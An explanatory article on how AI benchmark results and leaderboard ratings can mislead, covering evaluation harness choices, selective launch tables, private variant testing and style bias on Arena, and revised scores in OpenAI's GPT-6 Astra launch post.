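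In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on its semi-private games, which it does not publish but has to send to the developers' servers. It used two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own memory features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history into a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction.

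| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

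The harness mattered more than the effort level. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Across effort levels, scores varied by 45 points with the standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter, partly because the adapter scores were already close to 100%. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level.

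OpenAI had described the cause five weeks earlier, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found two problems in the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol gradually lost its early discoveries.

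Keeping Sol's reasoning and switching on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about one-sixth. Better results can cost less because a model that retains the rules produces less output on each move. Astra's table shows an odd pattern of costs, with maximum effort the cheapest setting under both harnesses. This probably has a related cause, since a model that reasons more before acting may need fewer moves to finish a game.

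This explanation does not fit one row of the table, where Astra scored twice as high under the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so a difference of a few points means little, but a difference of almost 18 points is harder to attribute to chance. Astra may have written more of its reasoning in its visible notes when it had no hidden reasoning to lose, but that is only a guess.

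Other work also suggests that memory is a large part of the difficulty. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can consult later. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using one graphics processor and no internet access. The competition uses its own games, and Frieder built the system for this benchmark, so the score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

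OpenAI's launch table listed scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra on its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". TNW, a technology news site, points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. The table therefore shows a gain of 92.1 points from Sol to Astra. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 54.9 points. The other 37 points come from the change of harness.

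Comparing both models with the adapter would be just as fair, but it would require Sol's adapter score on the semi-private games. The closest available figure is Sol's 38.3% on the public games, which would make the gain about 62 points. Astra was a very large advance by either comparison, and OpenAI did not need the mixed one to show it.

### A common harness or a tailored one

ARC Prize argues for a minimal harness partly because, if every model gets the same interface, differences in score can't come from one company's better software. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Another concern is that people may build their own intelligence into a harness. The Decoder reported that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

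OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their past reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and Codex run them that way. If a harness deletes that reasoning, it tests the model in a setup that few customers will use. OpenAI says it had already traced at least one other surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages.

The Opus 4.6 result is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but Astra's adapter contained none. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but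 accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

A common harness isn't entirely neutral either, because deleting hidden reasoning hurts a model trained to rely on it more than one trained to write good notes. Deleting it also complicates the comparison with humans. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The adapter seems the fairer condition here, because the people who set that baseline could remember their thoughts between moves.

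The choice of harness can also change how models rank. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives later results under the standard harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists much higher scores for the same models. Two of those higher scores match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so the third, for Claude Fable 5.2, is probably an adapter score too.

| Model | Standard harness | ARC Prize's results list |
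|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. When each model uses its own company's memory features, Fable trails Astra by 2 points and ties with Argon. A developer who plans to use those features therefore has little reason to choose between the three based on this test. A developer whose software must work with any company's model and keeps only visible notes has a strong reason to prefer Fable.

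ARC Prize decided to publish both results from then on, labeled separately, because it thinks the standard result shows how models compare under identical conditions and the adapter result shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. That seems the right decision, also because the standard scores still have room to rise, while the adapter scores can no longer show much progress. However, publishing both lets companies and journalists choose whichever figure suits them.

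### Settings in recent launch tables

Four companies released models in the first week of September 2026 and reported these scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE in their launch posts: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Marie warns against ranking the models by these scores, because no one ran all four in a single experiment. Google and Meta say they took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeats three scores from Anthropic's table.

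Marie has no objection to quoting a rival's published result if the test conditions match. The trouble is that a company often tunes the settings for its own new model and represents its rivals with older or lower-effort runs. The conditions can also differ a great deal under one benchmark name. On AutomationBench, a test of office work, the same two models got these scores:

| Source of the scores | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference |
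|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.9% | 19.6% | 7.3 points |
| Meta | 50.3% | 46.7% | 3.6 points |

Meta reports scores for Opus 5 and Sol that are 23 to 27 points higher than Anthropic's, which Marie attributes to some mixture of benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets and scoring. But Opus 5 has a modest lead in both companies' tables. Comparing Meta's score for one model with Anthropic's score for the other would give a meaningless lead of 31 points for Opus 5 or 20 points for Sol.

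OpenAI's launch post has many notes on such differences, some of which work against OpenAI's rivals and some in the rivals' favour. The Claude scores on BenchCAD reflect three changes that Anthropic made to the test, and the scores listed for Fable on ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym come from the less restricted Mythos. A more general note below the tables reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort."

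Reporting a model's best score across effort levels is reasonable because developers can choose the level, so the best score shows what they can obtain. But the highest of several noisy results is too high on average. Suppose a model's true score is the same at all six effort levels and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The best of the six will then be about 2.5 points above the true score on average. A rival model scored from a single run doesn't get this advantage. The rule can also produce a row or column of scores from different settings, so that no single configuration a customer could choose would achieve all of them.

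The ARC-AGI-3 score may be an example of the rule. TNW reports that a draft of the launch post that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result with the adapter at "max" effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at "high". OpenAI may have replaced the score from its highest effort setting with the best score from any setting. It is equally possible that the high-effort run finished too late for the draft. The 1.3-point change is much smaller than the 37 points that came from the harness, and it is separate from the edits OpenAI made to other scores after publication.

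OpenAI disclosed the harness, and any developer can switch on the same two settings through its API. But many readers missed the disclosure. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without the caveat.

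## Special model versions on public leaderboards

A launch score can also mislead if the developer tested a different version of the model from the one it released. The best-known case involved Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers. The site began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

### How votes become ratings

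A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site then reveals the models' names, and LMArena ignores later votes. There is no answer key to leak, and visitors keep asking new questions. By April 2025, Arena's ranking of language models had become one of the most influential, and Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by it.

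Ranking models by their plain win rates would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ so that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ),

and looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes. It publishes them on the scale used for chess ratings, where the chance of winning depends on the lead D in points:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

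A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of decided votes, 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%.

The leading models are much closer together than that. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary in Chinese, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November 2026 with 1527 points and Meta's Muse Wonder fourth with 1511. At those scores, voters would prefer Carbon to Muse Wonder about 52% of the time. Only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth, so a small change in a rating can move a model several places. Arena therefore also gives each model a "rank spread", the range of places it could hold given its own and its rivals' margins of error.

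The ratings measure what voters like, which is related to ability but not the same as it. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates from Arena data that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain from better models, and 71% for coding.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. In the launch announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and in the same sentence gave an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but Meta had not released it.

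After complaints, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles (paired comparisons). In them, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). Arena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It ranked 32nd by April 11, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Wiggers noted in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it trailed the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

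Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena did not expressly forbid customised models and that the entry's full name was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to please human voters, and it promised to tighten its rules.

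Meta disclosed that the version was experimental, but nobody could buy or download the model that scored 1417. A performance-to-cost ratio is only useful if both figures describe the same model. If the earlier Llama models on the leaderboard were the ordinary releases, as their names suggest, the 1417 score also overstated Meta's progress since those models.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to found a startup and, according to The Decoder, made many criticisms of Meta's AI operation in the interview, but his account matches what was already public about Arena. It may also apply to Llama 4's scores on other tests, such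 as the science benchmark GPQA, which outsiders can check by rerunning the tests.

### Private testing and the best of N

Meta had tested many more versions than the one it published. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of battles from the site in early 2025 to trace unreleased models to their developers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before the release of Llama 4, and 16 more on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

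Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study began when the company noticed that Arena was showing Cohere's model to voters less often than its rivals' models.

Testing many variants and publishing the best result raises the published rating even if the variants are equally good. Suppose all N variants have the true rating R, and each measured rating misses R by a random error with standard error σ. The highest of them will on average be

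R + m·σ,

where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

The standard error of a model's rating, σ, is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. This comes from dividing the standard error of the win rate, 0.5/√n, by 0.00144, the change in win rate per rating point between evenly matched models. The estimate ignores ties and the uncertainty in the opponents' ratings, but it is close to Arena's own figures. For 27,189 votes it gives a 95% margin of about 4 points, and 凤凰网 listed Claude Fable 5 with that many votes and a margin of 5.

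| Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected lead from noise, best of 10 | Expected lead from noise, best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 points | 17 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 30,000 | 2.0 points | 3 points | 4 points |

A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, yet it is larger than the gap between first and fourth place in November 2026.

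Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, since two identical models with margins of about 21 points should differ by about 12 on average. But a developer who can publish the better of two noisy results benefits from this noise, so the reply doesn't answer the objection.

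The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, while the formula above gives 14.

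Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If the winning variant gets 27,000 more votes after its first 3,000, only a tenth of the original bias remains. Arena is therefore right that the advantage is small and temporary when the variants are equally good, although a rating gets the most attention in launch week.

Variants of a model are seldom equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. If 27 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each gets 3,000 votes, the highest measured rating will be about 33 points above the variants' average. About 28 of those points reflect a better model and 5 are luck. Arena considers such testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But a company that tests 27 variants gets more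 of that help than one that tests two, and the 28 points measure only how much Arena's voters prefer the chosen variant to the average one. Customers don't get that improvement if the company releases a different variant, as Meta did.

### Access to Arena's questions and votes

Every battle also gives the developers of both models a question from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of 243 models to voters, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

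Arena data is useful partly because some questions recur. Of the questions Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the final training mix. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge.

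| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the study's abstract. Arena objects that the figure can't be applied to its leaderboard because ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters. That objection is fair for the exact figure, but ArenaHard rankings closely match Arena's, so training on the users' questions probably helps on both. The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without doing better on a multiple-choice exam.

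Another dispute is largely about what counts as an open model. Arena says the study puts open models at 8.8% of the data, when the true figure is 40.9%. The study counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from those with only downloadable weights (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The study also calls private testing an undisclosed policy. Arena answers that its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024, that every developer may use them, and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. But in the same reply Arena promises to "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules did not make this clear. Private testing was common, and by late April 2025 Arena was celebrating more than 300 pre-release tests.

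### How length, formatting and tone win votes

Voters liked the experimental Maverick's long, cheerful answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and model judges deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Arena tries to separate style from substance by adding style to the rating formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, describes the method. For a battle between models A and B, it fits

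ln(P/(1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γ·z,

where P is the chance that A wins, β is each model's strength and z measures the difference in style. For length, z starts from

(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B),

so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The fitted γ shows how much style is worth to voters, and the β values become ratings with that advantage removed.

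Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If z is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of the time against an equally good rival. That is equivalent to about 43 rating points, twice the noise advantage from picking the best of 27 variants with 1,000 votes each. After the adjustment, the top model stayed the same, but GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

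In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emoji to its formula for adjusting scores for style. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but length still had by far the largest coefficient, and the emoji coefficient was almost zero. The experimental Maverick dropped in rank after this adjustment, though the length of its answers had probably helped it more than its emoji.

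The adjustment can overcorrect. A longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, but the formula discounts that length as it would padding. LMSYS acknowledges this and says it hopes to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, LMArena returned its web search leaderboard to unadjusted ratings while it studied the question, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

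Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

LMArena says it is good when its tests help developers tune models to the preferences of millions of people. That argument is reasonable for tone and layout, because users have to read the answers, but less convincing for accuracy, which voters often can't check.

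### What the rules now require and still allow

The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* would keep the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard. They admit only models that the public can use, but a developer can get a rating shortly before release if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days.

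The rules also partly address the best-of-N effect. In 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked a rating as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, and required 2,000 new votes before removing the label. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's rating as "preliminary" if it first tested the model anonymously, and has kept that label until the model collects enough votes after its release. The current rules don't specify how many votes are enough.

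Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time, but Arena has done neither. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant, and they still receive conversation data from the tests. Only 20% of battles must be between public models, so unreleased models may appear in up to 80%. Arena did adopt another of the study's proposals and now keeps a public list of retired models.

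Developers can still list a model tuned for chat, as long as they release that version. In December 2025 Arena renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" to make clear which variant it had tested. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but the current rules no longer mention this option. A buyer who uses the same model with different instructions may get different answers from those Arena's voters judged.

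## Choosing which results to publish and revising them

A developer can test the same model it releases, on sound tasks and with disclosed settings, and still choose which results to publish. This selection can make the model look better than it is, even when every number in the launch table is accurate.

### How a table of accurate numbers can mislead

The top of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra charts results on five tests, including ARC-AGI-3, AutomationBench and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Astra led every listed rival on all five, and its median gain over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 23.3 points. The median gain was 6.9 points across the 33 measures of ability on which the full tables, further down the page, compare the two models.

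A developer can produce a difference like this without luck. Suppose a new model improves by 5 points on average across 20 tests, and the gains vary between tests with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the gains follow a bell curve, the five largest will average about 17 points. These five gains are real and would appear again in a re-run, unlike the lead from picking the luckiest of several model variants, but they aren't typical of the other 15.

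The choice of rivals also affects how a new model compares. Claude Fable 5.1 is missing from 18 of the 34 ability rows in OpenAI's tables, though Anthropic released it the same week as Astra, so many of those scores may not have existed yet. One of the missing scores is for the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, on which the tables list Astra at 67.0 and Claude Opus 5 at 68.1. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which Artificial Analysis published on launch day, put Fable 5.1 first with 70. The tables also omit Sol's score on Humanity's Last Exam, so readers can't tell whether Astra, which trails Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points, improved on that test.

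Refusals cause other gaps. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. On the medical test HealthBench Professional, it let Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI disclosed both choices, and both favor Anthropic more than counting refusals as failures would. A biologist choosing a model would still want to know how often it refuses.

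The settings used to test a rival's model can decide which model ranks first. In that week's launch tables, Opus 5 had three different scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Marie found 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3% in Meta's, while OpenAI gave 70.2%. Astra's 72.6% beats the two lower scores but not the highest. OpenAI had a good reason for choosing the score it did, because Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. But someone who reads only one table won't know that the ranking depends on which Opus 5 score it uses.

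Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports a similar caveat from November, when OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and noted that Fable's score excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. The exclusion could raise or lower Fable's score, depending on how hard those tasks were.

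Charts can exaggerate small differences. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and Sol 94.6%, a difference of about three questions out of 198. On a chart whose axis starts at zero, the two bars would look almost the same. If the axis started at 94%, Astra's bar would be more than three times as tall as Sol's. A developer could also truthfully say that Astra makes about a quarter fewer errors.

Finally, a developer can leave out whole tests. Astra beats Sol in all 33 rows of OpenAI's tables that compare them. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on tests of economically valuable tasks, banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. None of those tests has its own row in the tables. The two long-context rows come from a different test, MRCR, on which Astra gained 8.5 and 22.5 points. But OpenAI did include Artificial Analysis' overall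 Intelligence Index, on which Astra barely beat Sol (61.2 to 60.9) and trailed three Claude models.

### A year of launch announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied which benchmarks developers choose to report. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The releases came from 11 developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The team counted different sizes of a model as one release and minor variants of a benchmark as one benchmark. The announcements for 27 releases mentioned no benchmarks, and the rest mentioned 231 different ones in total.

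Of these 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Only about 7% were reported by six or more developers. The most frequent, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most frequent appeared in 16.0%.

Someone comparing two models from their announcements will therefore often find few tests in common. The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because it gives an obscure test the same weight as AIME 2025. Nearly three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. The sample also covers models that produce images, sound or video, which need their own tests. Readers can still compare models on a test that only one developer uses if that developer publishes rivals' scores on it.

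Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai called it a test of reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Labels can also be too broad. Humanity's Last Exam is classed as a test of general knowledge, but 41% of its questions are mathematics.

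Developers kept using Humanity's Last Exam after flaws in it were reported. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions came after that report, though mentions might have grown even faster without the criticism.

Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks now work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Their data support the first half of that claim better than the second, because they show which tests developers published but not which tests developers ran and left out. A test may appear only once because the next model did badly on it, or because it was too new, too easy or irrelevant to the next product. More than a quarter of the benchmarks dated from 2025, so developers had little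 time to reuse them in later releases.

The study also left out model cards and other technical documents, where developers often put less flattering results. For example, it found no safety benchmarks in the announcements, although developers do report safety tests in those documents. To prove that a developer hid a result, an investigator would need the developer's internal test records or a former employee's account.

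### The revisions to the GPT-6 Astra post

OpenAI changed its launch post for Astra several times within about a day. Forlini (2026) reconstructed the changes from internet archive copies in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it and restored it later that afternoon. The first archived copy is from 2:23 p.m., and a copy from 5:20 p.m. had different figures for the hallucination rate and four other measures. Most people could open the page by the time of the second copy.

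| Result | First version | Changes by September 4 | Later copy of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath, Sol | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
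| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

The FrontierMath changes helped Astra most. Its score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 to 19.6 points, then fell to 14.6 and eventually returned to 9.8. The new hallucination rates made Sol's rate 4.7 times Astra's instead of 2.9 times, but the gap between them shrank from 8.0 to 7.4 points.

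Other changes were unfavorable to Astra. The two Claude models' scores on HealthBench Professional rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points, and Sol's higher ExploitBench score reduced Astra's apparent progress in cybersecurity.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Different research teams calculate the results and send them to a central team for publication. OpenAI would not say why it had withdrawn the post, except that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

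Noise could explain even the largest change, since a model can easily gain or lose a few problems from one run to the next. The published FrontierMath scores fit a test of 41 problems, on which Fable 5.1 would have solved 36, then 32, then 34, then 36 again. But noise doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another. A rival's score copied from a leaderboard changes only if someone repeats the test or picks a different entry. The figures may still not be settled, since OpenAI's Filipino version of the post gives the older Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on FrontierMath and the English version gives it 87.8%.

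Companies sometimes rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised this as a possible explanation for the changes. They said that it can be done very quickly and is better for a company's marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He said the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading are all typically still shifting in the last days before a launch. He would like companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test.

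The later copy of the post supports Chen's reading. The changes that helped Astra most are gone, and those that remain help Anthropic, apart from 0.2 points on coding. A company trying to inflate its lead would probably not have gone back to less flattering numbers. However, the more flattering ones were online on the evening of the launch, when interest was highest. OpenAI's records of which tests it ran, and when, would settle the question, but the post doesn't include them or mention that the figures changed.

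### Tests that only the developer can run

The hallucination rate was especially hard to check because it came from one of OpenAI's own tests. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, and more than half of these dated from 2025. Ganhotra (2026) gives more recent examples in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It published no scores for other companies' models and did not explain what the test contains or how it had been checked. Anthropic reported an internal coding test that compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor.

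A private test's questions are less likely to leak into training data, and a company can design the test around the work its customers do. But outsiders have to take the result on trust, so the developer's description of the test matters more than usual.

OpenAI disclosed very little about the "Internal hallucination benchmark" in the Astra post. The table gives one score each for Astra (4.2%) and Sol (12.2%) and none for rivals. The benchmark probably measures something narrower than the share of answers with false facts, which is how many readers would interpret the scores. In the text of the post, OpenAI says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio between the two scores. On a knowledge test that Artificial Analysis ran, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, according to TNW.

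Reuel and Hardy complained that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't give the number of test items. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) seems to describe a different test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. It doesn't give the number of conversations or say who or what graded the answers.

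Readers can't judge the change from 4.2% to 2% without knowing the number of items. With 100 items, the difference between two such results would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a 2.2-point change would be ordinary noise. With 1,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, and the change would need another explanation. It's also unclear how OpenAI's general rule, that scores are "the maximum at any effort", applies to a measure on which lower is better.

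OpenAI disclosed much more about another of its own tests, ExploitBench (June–August 2026). It said the test used 20 security flaws and 13 Chrome releases, defined success, warned that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, and explained how the limit on turns had affected Sol. A rival could build a similar test from that description.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have rigged the internal tests in the Astra post. Astra beat Sol by 1.9, 2.6, 10.4 and 21.2 points on the four ability tests that OpenAI labels as internal, and its gains on outside tests were similar. Sol also scored lower than Anthropic's Fable 5 on two of the four internal tests, a result that a company designing a test to flatter itself would have avoided.

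### Disclosure rules

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a benchmark score would also publish:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and which tasks they removed
- which unstated details the hidden tests require
- what the tester did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

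He wants the same for companies' private tests. With an audit trail, readers would have known how far to trust Expert-SWE or the hallucination benchmark. The second score would have separated gains on SWE-bench Verified's sound tasks from gains on its broken ones. It would not have exposed the revisions to the Astra post, because it describes the benchmark, not the history of a score.

The reviewing takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro took 1,430 reviews by engineers, five for each suspicious task. After that, the second score takes almost no extra work, because it only means averaging the same results over fewer tasks. Publishing the hidden requirements of a private test could give away its questions, so a company might have to show the requirements to an outside auditor instead.

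Companies have adopted only parts of this. OpenAI published the findings of its two SWE-bench audits but, as Ganhotra points out, not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't calculate the second score. When it launched GPT-5.5, OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorisation to the SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic disclosed in its Opus 4.7 launch that its checks had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised.

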